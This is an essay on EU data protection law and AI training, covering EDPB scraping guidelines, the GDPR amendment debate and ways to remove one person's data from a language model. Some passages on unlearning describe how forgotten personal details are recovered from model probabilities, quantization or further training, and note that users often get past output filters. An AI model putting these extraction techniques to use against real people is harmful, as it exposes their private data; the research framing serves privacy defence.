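Wyczik argues in *Lost in (incidental) memorization* that the court mistook memorization incidental to training for copying, and stretched the meaning of reproduction too far. This objection has less force under the GDPR, where the test is whether someone can obtain information about a person rather than whether the model contains a copy of a work, as in copyright law. A model that paraphrases the race report about the treasurer's chemotherapy may not copy the report, but it still reveals her illness.

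The court ruled only partly for GEMA, dismissing its claim that ChatGPT had violated authors' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them. Holmen's complaint also concerns false output about a named person, but it relies on the GDPR's accuracy principle.

According to Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)*, the court recognised that removing training data from a model is difficult but still required OpenAI to prevent further violations. The firm suggests output filters, licences and retraining for later versions. OpenAI announced an appeal, and a higher court may refer the case to the CJEU. GEMA could prove its claim because it knew the lyrics and could ask ChatGPT for them, but few bystanders could do the same with their personal data.

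## The European draft rules on scraping and the plan to amend the GDPR

The Cologne judges had no common European guidance on sensitive data that a developer copies without wanting it. On 7 July 2026, the EDPB adopted draft guidelines on web scraping for generative AI that address this problem, and opened them to public comment. EDPB guidelines do not bind courts, but the national authorities that handle complaints generally follow them. Meanwhile, EU governments were negotiating a GDPR amendment that would settle some of the same questions by law.

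The draft guidelines apply to private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, hire someone else to do it, or reuse a dataset that another organisation scraped. They don't cover a company's use of its own data, which excludes most of Meta's training on Facebook posts. They also don't cover organisations that scrape data and make it available to others without training models themselves, a description that fits Common Crawl. The GDPR can still apply in both cases.

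### When a developer must contact people

Article 14 of the GDPR requires a controller to tell people if it got their data from another source. Article 14(5)(b) lifts the duty to tell them individually if doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. According to the EDPB, the developer must weigh that effort against the effect on people of not knowing. It makes this assessment for the dataset as a whole, considering how many people are in it, how old the data is and what safeguards exist. So a developer that scraped Nuala's mobile number could text her, but it doesn't have to if the dataset also covers millions of people it can't reach.

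In one EDPB example, a developer collects a very large volume of social media and forum posts, some twenty years old, with no direct identifiers. It may publish a general notice instead of writing to anyone. In another, a developer fine-tunes a model on two years of discussion in a closed group of 5,000 people, and the data includes their full names and email addresses. That developer must inform each of them.

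An ordinary web crawl falls between the two examples, because it is huge and partly old but full of names. The developer in the first example also leaves out pages on which people are directly identifiable. Minamoto and colleagues found names in about 41% of their Japanese web texts, so doing the same with a general crawl could remove about two fifths of it. The EDPB adds that controllers should not rely on the exception routinely unless they process data for archiving, research or statistics. But a commercial developer with a crawl of billions of pages seems to have no other option, so the exception will probably be the normal case.

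A developer that relies on the exception must publish the information it would otherwise have sent, including the kinds of personal data, the purpose, the legal basis, the sources and the characteristics of its crawler. If it cannot list every source, it should list as many as possible, describe the types it left out and explain why. The EDPB also recommends, but does not require, publishing a searchable list of domains and web addresses with the dates of collection. That would help bystanders more than anything else in the notice, since Nuala could look up the rowing club's site and find out whether the developer had copied it.

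Article 11 can also limit what she may demand. A developer that has no need to identify people doesn't have to gather extra information just to comply with the GDPR. If it can show that it cannot identify the person making a request, the rights in Articles 15 to 20, which include access, correction and erasure, do not apply unless that person supplies enough information to be identified.

Article 11 gives a developer limited help with text, because a page with the words "Nuala Tarrant" already identifies her. The developer may need to tell her apart from others with the same name, but she can resolve that by naming her club. The rights that Article 11 can set aside also don't include the right to object in Article 21, so a developer cannot use it to dismiss an objection, though the developer still needs something to search for. Removing names protects people from exposure but makes it harder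 for them to find their data and have it deleted.

### The balancing test

Private developers mostly rely on legitimate interest, and the EDPB says that narrower collection criteria may be crucial to showing that they need the data. This is a problem for developers whose crawlers follow every link they find, because they can't predict well what they will collect.

Factors that weigh against the developer in the balancing test include data on children, location or finances, the large volume of data collected, and the difficulty of removing data from a trained model. The EDPB also mentions that people who write anonymously may censor themselves if they fear that a model, especially one with a search tool, could identify them.

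People's reasonable expectations also count, and they depend heavily on the website. For example, someone can expect developers to train on a post if the platform is open, warns users about scraping and does not prohibit it, but not if the platform blocks bots and states that it does not allow AI training.

Another pair of examples concerns what the developer does. A company that collects many public voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator, and takes no extra steps to protect the data or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. A second company trains a text model only on open sources where the people concerned have manifestly made the content public. It also respects copyright holders' objections, limits memorization, restricts harmful output, lists its sources and makes it easy for people to use their rights. The EDPB says the test "may generally be considered as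 met" in the second case.

An ordinary web crawl doesn't fit any of the examples that favour the developer, because those examples cover people who published their own data. To match the last one, a developer would have to leave out news reports, club websites and any forum where people write about each other. The person in the first platform example received a warning about scraping because they had an account, but Nuala would get no warning if someone else posted about her.

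A developer that fails the balancing test can add safeguards, but the EDPB does not count measures the law already requires. Its suggestions include an updated public list of scraped sites, an opt-out list that people can join before collection starts, and a right to object that goes beyond the legal minimum. The suggestion closest to Nuala's case is to leave out open sites where people cannot be considered aware that their data is accessible, such as an online directory in which anyone can look up a name, address and contact details.

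### Sensitive data that a developer did not want

Processing special category data on the basis of legitimate interest also requires an exception under Article 9. The EDPB accepts that developers often cannot tell whether a page contains such data until they have copied it, and that they will collect some despite their precautions. It considers this collection unlawful unless EU law justifies it, and looks for a justification in GC and Others, where the CJEU applied the Article 9 ban to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities".

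Developers can use this reasoning only for what the EDPB calls incidental and residual collection, meaning processing that a developer does not intend and takes measures to prevent, but that still happens to some degree. A developer that does nothing to keep health data out therefore can't rely on its lack of interest in that data. Masking email and IP addresses, as FineWeb's curators did, does not prevent the collection of health data.

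The developer must assess its own case and be able to show that it meets four conditions:

- its processing has relevant similarities with that of a search engine;
- it processes special category data only incidentally and residually, and never intentionally;
- it is difficult or impossible to assess whether and to what extent the collection includes such data, and therefore to prevent its collection;
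- it takes measures, within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, to prevent the dissemination of such data.

The EDPB lists duties that start before crawling begins, so it is stricter than the Cologne ruling, which applied the ban only after a request. Those early duties are harder to derive from GC and Others, because the CJEU tied a search engine's duties to requests. But they are much more useful to bystanders, most of whom will never make a request.

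The comparison with search engines is the least certain of the four conditions. The EDPB doesn't say whether training a model resembles running a search engine, and none of its seven examples deals with special category data. It also stresses that the ruling is not a general exemption. If an authority decided that the two activities are too different, scraping would be unlawful whenever some sensitive data got through, however good the filters were. The EDPB presumably doesn't expect this result, since the rest of the chapter sets out what developers must do.

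### One forum post, from collection to chatbot

Suppose a member of a public rowing forum writes that Nuala Tarrant, the treasurer of a Waterford club, is missing the season because of chemotherapy. The post contains health data about her, but she did not write it, so the exception for data that people have manifestly made public about themselves does not apply. A developer that scrapes the forum therefore has to rely on the four conditions.

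Before collection, the EDPB requires developers to set precise criteria, filter out special category data, and exclude whole types of site that typically contain data on vulnerable people. This would likely exclude a cancer support forum but not a rowing forum, where hardly anything is medical. The developer should still skip the rowing forum if its owner blocks bots with robots.txt or a CAPTCHA.

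**After collection**, the developer must delete any special category data immediately or as soon as it identifies it. Pattern matching would miss the sentence about Nuala's illness, so the developer needs a classifier that can recognise health details about a named person, and such classifiers still make many mistakes. If Nuala asks for deletion, the developer must comply if her request plausibly indicates that the data is sensitive. A link to the post should be enough, since requiring a medical certificate would defeat the purpose.

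**During development**, the developer must prevent people from extracting special category data from the model. The EDPB expects the developer to test the model, make sure it resists the best known privacy attacks, and filter its outputs. A model is unlikely to have memorized a sentence that occurs once in the training data, but forum members often quote each other, and each quotation adds another copy. A filter that blocks health claims about private individuals would protect Nuala even if the developer had never heard of her. The filter would have to allow an answer about a politician who had publicly announced an illness.

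**Once the model is in use**, the company that runs it in a product must monitor its output constantly, even if another company trained it. If the chatbot mentions Nuala's chemotherapy, the company must act immediately, for instance by improving the filter or blocking certain prompts. If the developer has released the weights, every company that builds a chatbot on them needs its own filter. The draft has no procedure for passing Nuala's complaint from one company to the others.

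### What developers can't know and can't delete

Developers can object that these duties assume they know what personal data they hold and about whom. The EDPB accepts that a scraper may struggle to determine this. It also accepts that it is "not obvious" how such a controller can demonstrate compliance, as the GDPR requires, but insists that the controller must do so anyway.

The exception applies only if sensitive data is hard to detect, so a developer with a good classifier can no longer claim that it couldn't tell. A developer that makes no effort doesn't qualify either, because it must also take measures, and the EDPB expects those measures to keep up with the best available techniques. As classifiers improve, all developers will have less room to excuse the sensitive data they miss.

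It isn't clear how much sensitive data a developer's filters are allowed to miss today. If sensitive details were as common as Minamoto and colleagues found in Japanese web texts, the 9.7 billion web pages left in Olmo 3's data after deduplication would include about 4.5 million pages with such details. A filter that caught 95% of them would still let through about 226,000. The Swiss court in the Street View case accepted that about 1% of faces would stay visible, but the EDPB sets no figure, so a developer cannot tell whether 226,000 pages would count as residual.

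Another objection is that some of the duties depend on methods that don't work yet. The EDPB includes unlearning among the measures for models in use, but acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. It therefore leaves unlearning to "the longer term", when it may replace filters or retraining if techniques improve enough to "guarantee deletion of specific data from a model". Until then, the developer has to block output containing the data.

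That is a reasonable answer for developers, since retraining a large model over one forum post would be disproportionate. It is less satisfactory for Nuala, because if the model memorized her illness, the information stays in its weights. The EDPB accepted in its 2024 opinion that weights can contain personal data. To filter her name, the company must also keep a record of it, and perhaps of what the model must not reveal about her.

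### The Commission's proposal

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several EU laws on data, privacy and cybersecurity. Its changes to the GDPR would have affected bystanders in three ways.

A new Article 88c would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law requires consent or the person's interests outweigh the company's. It would also have required safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. Under the existing Article 21, people who object must give grounds relating to their own situation, and the controller can refuse if it has compelling reasons.

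The Commission also proposed a new exception to Article 9 for special category data in AI development and operation. A company would have to take measures to avoid collecting such data and to remove any it found in its datasets or its model. If removal took disproportionate effort, the company would have to keep the data out of the model's output and away from third parties. These duties are close to those the EDPB later derived from GC and Others, but under the Commission's proposal a developer would not have to show any similarity to a search engine.

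The Commission also wanted to narrow the definition of personal data, so that information about a person would not count as personal for an organisation that could not identify that person.

Lokke Moerel, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, argued that the AI provisions would create more problems than they solved (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*).

### How legitimate interest for AI came back

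The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments vote on laws. The Council's presidency passes to a different country every six months. Cyprus held it in the first half of 2026 and Ireland in the second.

Under Cyprus's Council presidency, the governments removed much of the proposal. They rejected the new definition of personal data, and in April Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reported that they had also turned against Article 88c. The EDPB and the EU's data protection supervisor had accepted the article in February on condition that it came with safeguards, Agence Europe noted.

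Some governments thought the Council had kept too much of the proposal and others too little. In the Council of the EU's *Digital omnibus on GDPR/P2B* (2026), Latvia objected to an exception for AI alone because the GDPR is technologically neutral, applying the same rules whatever technology a controller uses. In the Council's *Comments on the Presidency revised compromise text (P2B, GDPR, e-privacy/cookies, cyber)* (2026), Denmark complained in June that, with Article 88c gone and the exception for sensitive data cut back, it was hard to see any real simplification for AI.

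Cyprus kept the exception for sensitive data but proposed limiting it to incidental and residual processing. The Presidency explained in a Council of the EU note that the exception was meant for a controller that does not intend to process sensitive data but ends up doing so as a result of its main activity. In May, Cyprus's revised proposal excluded data collected through prompts from the exception, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. Under that draft, if a friend typed Nuala's diagnosis into a chatbot, the company could not rely on the exception to train on it.

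In September, a draft by the Irish Presidency leaked, and noyb's *AI* (2026) published it with comments from Germany. The draft restored the provision on legitimate interest for AI, now as Article 88bis. The governments agreed on their position on 21 October and published it the next day as document ST 14756/2026.

According to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*, Article 88bis of the agreed text would let companies process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest, without consent. The balancing test would still apply because it is part of that legal basis. Safeguards and the right to object under Article 21 would apply to all AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Training data could contain sensitive data only as an incidental remainder. A company that found some would have to delete it or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the output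 and away from third parties.

The table sets the EDPB's draft, which interprets the current law, beside the two proposals for changing it.

| | EDPB draft, July 2026 | Commission, November 2025 | Council, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate interest for AI training | Possible if the developer passes the balancing test | Written into the GDPR, with the balancing test | Written into the GDPR, with the balancing test |
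| Right to object | Article 21; a broader right is a suggested safeguard | Unconditional | Article 21 |
| Leftover special category data | Allowed under four conditions drawn from GC and Others | New exception, with a duty to avoid collecting such data | New exception, limited to incidental and residual data |
| If the developer finds such data | Delete it from datasets; block it in the output; unlearn it once methods allow | Remove it, or protect it if removal takes disproportionate effort | Delete it, or block it if deletion is technically impossible |
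| Definition of personal data | Unchanged | Narrower | Unchanged, with a new rule on pseudonymised data |

The difference between disproportionate effort and technical impossibility matters for trained models. Retraining without Nuala's forum post is expensive but technically possible, so a strict reading of the Council's condition would require it. The governments probably didn't intend this, since their May draft, as reported by Agence Europe, also made an exception for disproportionate effort, such as re-engineering the model.

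The rule on pseudonymised data, in which codes or placeholders replace names, brings back part of the Commission's narrower definition. Cornelißen explains that under this rule such data would not be personal for a third party that cannot identify the people behind it, but would become personal again if that party passed it to someone who can. A developer that bought a pseudonymised dataset might therefore claim that the GDPR did not apply to its training. That claim would often fail for free text. If the seller replaced Nuala's name in the forum post but left "treasurer of the Waterford club", anyone could identify her with a quick search.

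### What noyb and the governments say

Two days after the vote, noyb called the Council's position a "digital expropriation" of Europeans. It argues that the position would automatically make any use of personal data "in the context of AI" lawful, including decades-old posts and data about people who have never been an AI company's customers. It says the safeguards add nothing because Article 21, and Article 24 on organisational measures, already apply to all processing.

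noyb goes too far in saying that the processing would be automatically lawful. If Article 88bis refers to legitimate interest in the GDPR's existing sense, as Cornelißen reports, a company would still have to show that it needs the data and that people's rights do not outweigh its interest. Companies already rely on this basis for AI training.

The amendment could still change how courts and authorities weigh developers' interests against those of the people in the data. The Cologne judges already relied on the AI Act, although it gives no special permission for such training. An article that named AI development as a legitimate interest would give later judges a much stronger reason to favour the developer. noyb is right that the safeguards, as reported, add little. The Council's text would give bystanders a weaker right to object than the Commission's, since they would again have to explain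 why their situation deserves an exception.

Another of noyb's criticisms is that the article would cover operating AI as well as developing it. A company could therefore rely on it to run customer records through an AI tool, but not to do the same task with ordinary software. This is close to Latvia's concern about technological neutrality.

The governments' published reasons are mostly economic. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents the agreement as simplification, and Thomas Byrne, the Irish minister of state for European affairs, said it would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation" (quoted by White). The Presidency had also argued that a targeted exception for sensitive data would give controllers legal certainty. This argument is stronger, because developers currently rely on a comparison with search engines that an authority might reject.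 noyb doubts the economic case, arguing that most European companies lack the data and capital to compete with American ones and would gain least from looser rules. It also objects that the Commission used a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

Ireland's role has also drawn criticism because many American AI companies have their European headquarters there. The Brussels Times' *Leaked AI proposal, open letter, Google drinks* (2026) reports that some experts doubted Ireland could be an honest broker, and that protesters gathered across the street from a reception Google held for the Presidency.

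noyb names Germany among the main supporters of Article 88bis, and Germany's leaked comments favoured looser rules for AI. But *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Germany voted against the Council's position as a whole, as did Austria and Estonia. Germany's reported objections included weak protection for trade secrets and the lack of an advance assessment of the cookie rules, so it was not voting against AI training. According to Rudl, the Council also wants the Commission to report on whether the obligations are proportionate for small and medium-sized companies.

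### Parliament's position

The European Parliament has not yet agreed on its position. Its civil liberties and industry committees published a joint draft report on 25 June 2026, which largely preserves the GDPR's safeguards on people's rights and automated decisions, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to the *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. In early October the political groups' positions still differed widely, according to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026).

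Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. Negotiations with the Council and the Commission can start only after that, and any part of the text may change during them. If the exception for sensitive data stays in the text, the EDPB will have to revise its four conditions, because developers would no longer need the comparison with search engines. For now, a developer that finds a mention of Nuala's illness in its training data has to work with the current GDPR and the EDPB's draft interpretation of it.

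## Removing one person from a trained model

Suppose Nuala Tarrant asks a developer to remove her from its chatbot. The developer scraped three pages that contain her mobile number. A rowing club's contact page lists her name and number. The club's race report mentions her chemotherapy and has her number in its footer. On a rowing forum, a member copied the report's sentence about her illness and added her number so that people could send good wishes.

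*Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026), guidance from the French data protection authority, CNIL, recommends that the developer tell the person making a request whether it is applying the request to the training data, the model or both. The methods for removing data from a training set and from a model are very different, and so is what remains afterward.

### Deleting the pages from the dataset

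The developer can search its training text for her name and number and delete what it finds. This takes some computing time but no new technique. The main difficulty is knowing what to search for, since the number may appear with the Irish country code on one page and without it on another. The CNIL suggests that a developer with a very large scraped dataset ask the person for the addresses of the relevant web pages and keep an index of the addresses it scraped, as Common Crawl does, though the GDPR does not require it to keep every address. Nuala can easily supply the addresses of the club's two pages. She may not know about the forum post, but a search for her number would find it.

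The developer must also decide how much to delete. The race report is mostly about other people, so removing one sentence and the footer would be enough. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that this is harder to decide for photographs. A request to remove pictures of someone might or might not cover family photographs or pictures with the person in the background.

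The developer normally has a month to answer, and can take two more if the request is complex. It must also tell anyone it gave the dataset to about the deletion, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. Nuala can ask for access to her data again afterwards, but she has to trust the answer, whereas a regulator could search the dataset.

None of this changes the model. To find out whether the model retained anything, the developer can prompt it repeatedly with the text that came before the number on each page. The CNIL recommends this kind of test. It also lets developers ask the person for prompts that reveal the data, though a rowing club treasurer would probably struggle to provide them.

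The CNIL accepts that developers generally cannot find everything a model has memorized about someone, and that they may be able to refuse a request for that reason. *Models in the dark* (Graßhoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of correction and erasure in AI models, warns that reading this broadly would give developers a dangerous loophole. When tests find nothing but cannot rule out memorization, the CNIL wants the developer to tell the person so.

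Such a test will usually find no trace of a number that occurs on only three pages. But suppose the forum thread was quoted many times before the developer scraped it, and the model completes Nuala's number in 3 of every 100 attempts. The developer now has to do something about the model.

### Blocking the answer

The quickest remedy is an output filter, which checks each answer before the user sees it. A filter can apply a general rule, such as replacing any private person's phone number with a placeholder, or use a list of people who have asked for removal. The CNIL prefers general rules. A list is a sensitive record, and the way it changes the chatbot's answers can make it easier to work out who is on it.

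In late 2024, ChatGPT users discovered a crude name filter that cut off the chatbot's answer with an error message when it was about to include certain names, including David Mayer, Brian Hood and Jonathan Turley. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal. Turley, an American law professor, had written about ChatGPT falsely accusing him of sexual harassment. OpenAI said that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged David Mayer's name.

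The filter matched names, so it also affected other people with the same name. Another Brian Hood could not get ChatGPT to finish a letter with his name in it. Few people are called Nuala Tarrant, but a filter on her name would still stop the club's secretary from using the chatbot to tidy up minutes that mention her.

The developer could block her number instead, which would affect nobody else. A filter would need to catch the number with spaces, with the country code and spelled out in words. Her illness is harder to block because a model can describe it in many ways and in any language.

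Filters cost little to run, but Bogen and colleagues note that a filter may need to hold the information the person wanted deleted. Filtering also leaves the model's weights unchanged. OpenAI offered Max Schrems this kind of remedy when it said it could block answers about him but not correct his date of birth.

Anyone can test a filter by questioning the chatbot, but only with the wordings they think of. The CNIL accepts filters where retraining would be disproportionate, provided the developer shows that users cannot get around them. Graßhoff and colleagues note that users have often got past such filters, and see little role for them in erasure except as an emergency measure.

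### Editing the number out of the weights

Model editing changes selected weights by calculation, without another round of training. The most detailed test on personal data comes from Ruzzetti, Xompero and colleagues (2025), in *Private Memorization Editing*. They treat part of each layer of a language model as a lookup table, in which a pattern produced by the prompt (a key) retrieves a pattern that helps determine the next word (a value). Their method has four steps:

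1. Prompt the model with the 200 tokens that came before each personal detail in the training data, and list the details it reproduces.
2. For each one, calculate what the last layer would have to produce for the model to output a harmless placeholder, such as "phone_number".
3. Estimate how much each layer contributed to the original answer.
4. Change each layer's weights so that the same prompt retrieves that layer's share of the placeholder.

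The change to a layer is

Δ = (V\* − V₀\*) K\*ᵀ (K₀K₀ᵀ + K\*K\*ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K\* contains the keys for the details to be removed, V₀\* their present values and V\* the new ones. K₀K₀ᵀ, which the researchers estimated from Wikipedia, summarises the keys that ordinary text produces and limits how much the edit disturbs everything else.

The researchers tested the method on three open models trained on the Pile. The table shows how many email addresses GPT-J reproduced from prompts of different lengths, before and after applying each of four methods. MEMIT and GRACE are earlier editing methods, and DeMem trains the model to paraphrase instead of copying. All four used the 200-token prompts to change the model.

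| Prompt length | Before | Private Memorization Editing | MEMIT | GRACE | DeMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 353 | 1 | 1 | 313 | 25 |
| 100 tokens | 476 | 1 | 1 | 386 | 33 |
| 200 tokens | 537 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 33 |

GRACE almost eliminated address leaks for the 200-token prompts it had used but did little for shorter prompts. A developer who tested only the 200-token prompts would have thought the addresses were gone.

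With the longest prompts, the new method cut the number of leaked phone numbers from 161 to 5. The researchers then edited out all the email addresses, phone numbers and web addresses that GPT-J had leaked. In their summary, they report that leaks fell from 2,655 to 5, but their detailed counts for the three prompt lengths add up to only 2,179 before the edit, and that total can include the same address three times. Prompts containing only a person's name produced 114 correct details before the edit and none after. The edited model scored almost the same on standard tests, and its output contained no new correct details, unlike in the experiments where deleting some email addresses exposed others.

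These are the best published results for removing personal data after training. The methods suit Nuala's phone number well, because the developer has the three pages and knows exactly what to replace. They don't help with her illness, which can be described in many ways. Ruzzetti and colleagues say their method cannot handle such context-dependent private information. They also tested only the model's most likely answer to each prompt. An edited model could still produce the number in a few of a thousand attempts even when it is no longer the most likely answer, so the developer should run the test that gave 3 in 100 again, with many more attempts.

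### The model that never saw the pages

The usual standard for judging a removal is a model trained from scratch on the same data without the deleted part. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs*, argue that researchers should use the word unlearning only for methods that aim to produce a model nearly indistinguishable from this retrained one.

By this standard, a model may refuse to answer without having forgotten anything, and it may answer correctly by guessing even if the removal worked. A model that never saw Nuala's pages would still answer questions about rowing clubs, so becoming evasive about them would move a model further from the standard.

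The standard covers only the pages on the list. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, call this narrower aim untraining and treat erasure requests as an example of it. They reserve "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour, including examples nobody has listed. If a fourth page with Nuala's number is still in the dataset, the developer could untrain the other three perfectly and the model might still retain the number. If the model never memorized her pages, perfect untraining would leave it almost unchanged.

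### Unlearning by further training

Most unlearning methods for language models train the finished model a little more. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the text. Gradient ascent does the reverse on the text to be forgotten:

1. The developer collects the passages about Nuala, called the forget set.
2. A program runs the model on them and calculates the loss.
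3. It adjusts the weights slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
4. It repeats this until the model stops producing the number.

Loss has no upper limit, because a probability can always get closer to zero. If the program continues for too long, the model loses abilities unrelated to Nuala. Developers therefore add other text, called a retain set. One variant, gradient difference, also lowers the loss on the retain set. Another penalises the model if its predictions on the retain set differ from the original model's.

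Negative preference optimization takes smaller steps as the passage to be forgotten becomes less probable. It is adapted from methods that train chatbots on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse answer, which here is the passage. Let *r* be the passage's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original. The simplest version multiplies each step of gradient ascent by 2*r*/(1 + *r*). This factor starts at 1 and falls to 0.18 when the probability is a tenth of its original value, and to 0.02 when it is a hundredth. The smaller steps damage the model less than plain gradient ascent does.

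A third approach, called preference optimization, trains the model to answer questions about the person being removed with a refusal such as "I don't know". All of these methods need only a tiny fraction of the computing used for the original training.

To compare such methods, Maini and colleagues created the TOFU benchmark in 2024. They had GPT-4 write profiles of 200 fictitious authors, with 20 questions and answers about each, and trained models on them. Because the authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only from this training. Each method must then remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people) while keeping the rest.

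TOFU compares an unlearned model with one trained without the authors to be forgotten. For each question, it computes a ratio between the probabilities the model gives to wrong answers and to the correct one. A statistical test then checks whether the two models' ratios differ detectably. A separate score measures what the unlearned model still knows about the remaining authors, real authors and the world. None of the methods that Maini and colleagues tried unlearned effectively. For the smallest request, which covers two authors, even passing the test would be weak evidence of forgetting, because a test on only 40 questions can miss large differences.

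According to Yoon and colleagues, some later studies have used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a method as successful if it stopped the chatbot from giving the right answers. A chatbot that refuses every question would also do well on that measure.

### How forgotten details come back

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested unlearning on data much more like Nuala's. They invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, a blood type, a postcode and a social insurance number, and trained two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models had memorized all of these details. They then tried to remove a few people's details with five unlearning methods.

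The methods worked by the usual measure. After gradient ascent with a penalty for drifting, the 7-billion-parameter model answered every question about the postcodes it had been trained to forget with nonsense. But the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcodes' content from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking. A model that had never seen the postcodes would not consistently rank them last, so the low ranking revealed them.

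Training the model to refuse hid the details even less well. The table shows the same model's average error when it answered freely and when the researchers restricted it to answers of the right form, such as a blood type.

| Detail to be forgotten | Error when answering freely | Error when limited to answers of the right form |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
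| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

Personal details were hardest to recover after negative preference optimization. But the model had forgotten less to begin with (its error on years of birth was only 55%), and a wider search still found the postcodes more easily than random guessing did. Hu and colleagues found that settings which prevented recovery often damaged the model's other abilities. The same recovery methods found nothing in a model trained without the details, which confirms the leaks came from the unlearned data.

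The test was hard on the methods in some respects, because the researchers had full access to the weights and knew the exact question and the form of the answer. Someone who had downloaded the model could inspect the probabilities in the same way, but a stranger who can only type questions into a chatbot could not. The researchers unlearned postcodes for only five people, and they measured errors character by character, so the 97% is not a share of whole postcodes.

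Unlearned content can also return without an attacker. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount of further training brought it back, and others in which rewording or translating the question was enough. Quantization, which rounds a model's weights so that it runs on cheaper hardware, can also restore it, because unlearning often changes the weights only slightly and rounding can undo such small changes. Hu and colleagues found that quantization alone recovered few of the private details in their study, though it helped when they combined it with their other methods. A company that fine-tunes a released model for customer service could make Nuala's number easier to extract without knowing that it was ever in the model.

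Nuala has no way of checking any of this. An auditor with access to the weights could run recovery tests, but a test that recovers nothing shows only that one method did not work. A direct comparison would need a model retrained without her data, and unlearning is meant to avoid that retraining. Unlearning can also create a leak. Graßhoff and colleagues describe attacks that compare a model's answers before and after an update to work out what the developer removed.

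### Retraining

If the developer trains a new model from scratch without the three pages, those pages cannot influence it. The CNIL calls retraining the most effective remedy, but very expensive.

Legal opinion is divided on whether a person can demand full retraining. Graßhoff and colleagues quote legal scholars who argue that Article 17 of the GDPR entitles people to it because no other method comes with a proven guarantee. The CNIL weighs the sensitivity of the data and the risk to the person against the cost. In one of its examples, a developer may in principle refuse to remove a public figure from a large language model that accurately describes that person's office. In another, a model for insurers reveals the settlement of a private person's claim, and the developer must in principle offer a solution. Nuala's case is closer to the insurance example because she is a private person and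 the data concerns her health, but her developer's costs are those of the public figure example.

The likely compromise is to retrain periodically and handle many requests together, with a filter in the meantime, as the CNIL suggests. If a developer trains a new model every six months and has 5,000 requests by then, deleting those people's data adds almost nothing to the cost of a run it had already planned. This works only if the developer trains the new model from scratch, because whatever the old model memorized about a person may carry over if its training continues.

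Sharded retraining is a way to make exact removal cheaper. The developer prepares for it before training:

1. It divides the data into separate parts, or shards, and records which page went into which shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard, adding the data in slices and saving a copy of the model after each slice.
3. It combines the models' predictions, for instance by a vote.
4. When someone asks for deletion, it retrains only the models whose shards contained that person's data, starting from the last copy saved before the data came in.

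With 20 shards, removing Nuala's three pages means retraining at most three models, or 15% of the training. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If ten people each have three pages scattered at random, about 79% of the models need some retraining on average. The developer could reduce this by putting all of one person's pages in the same shard, but it rarely knows whose pages they are.

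A model trained on a twentieth of the data is also much weaker, and for language models, combining 20 such models does not make up for this. Bogen and colleagues add that developers cannot apply such methods to a model already trained in the normal way, such as Llama 3. Nuala's developer would have had to choose sharding years earlier.

Even full retraining can leave personal data exposed. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (2026) proves that for some tasks, an attacker who controls a few people's data and has it deleted can reconstruct nearly all the remaining training data, even if the developer retrains perfectly every time. Those tasks are mathematical constructions, so the proof doesn't show that chatbots leak in this way. Older copies of the model are a more immediate problem. Graßhoff and colleagues call models that others build on an earlier one "models in the dark",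 because companies in the chain seldom know who is more than one step away. The CNIL suggests contracts that oblige customers to use only the latest version. A developer that published the old weights for download can only ask people to delete them.

An outsider cannot easily verify retraining either. Membership inference on large models is little better than guessing, so a regulator would have to inspect the developer's records of which files went into the new model.

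### Whether unlearning can do what the law expects

Bogen and colleagues, a group of computer scientists and lawyers, argue that policymakers expect too much of unlearning because the word covers two different aims. Removal takes away the influence of training data on a model, and suppression stops the model from producing certain outputs. Suppression may leave the information in the weights, and even after removal the model may still produce the information by generalising from other data.

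In one of their examples, a developer deletes every copy of a phone number and retrains, but the new model might still produce those digits because it has learned the format of phone numbers. In another, a user tells a model someone's address and other details and asks about that person's health. The model could correctly infer sensitive information from what it learned about similar people, even though it never saw any data about this person. No change to a model can prevent people from putting a harmless answer to harmful use. They therefore doubt that unlearning will ever achieve full legal compliance, and want lawmakers and judges to decide what counts as a reasonable best effort.

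The warning about suppression is well supported, since Hu and colleagues recovered details that models appeared to have forgotten. The warning about removal matters less for Nuala's phone number than for her illness. A retrained model could produce the number by chance about once in ten million attempts, and a stranger who saw it would have no reason to believe it was hers. But if a user mentions that the treasurer has lost her hair and is missing the season, any competent model will suggest chemotherapy, whatever data the developer deleted.

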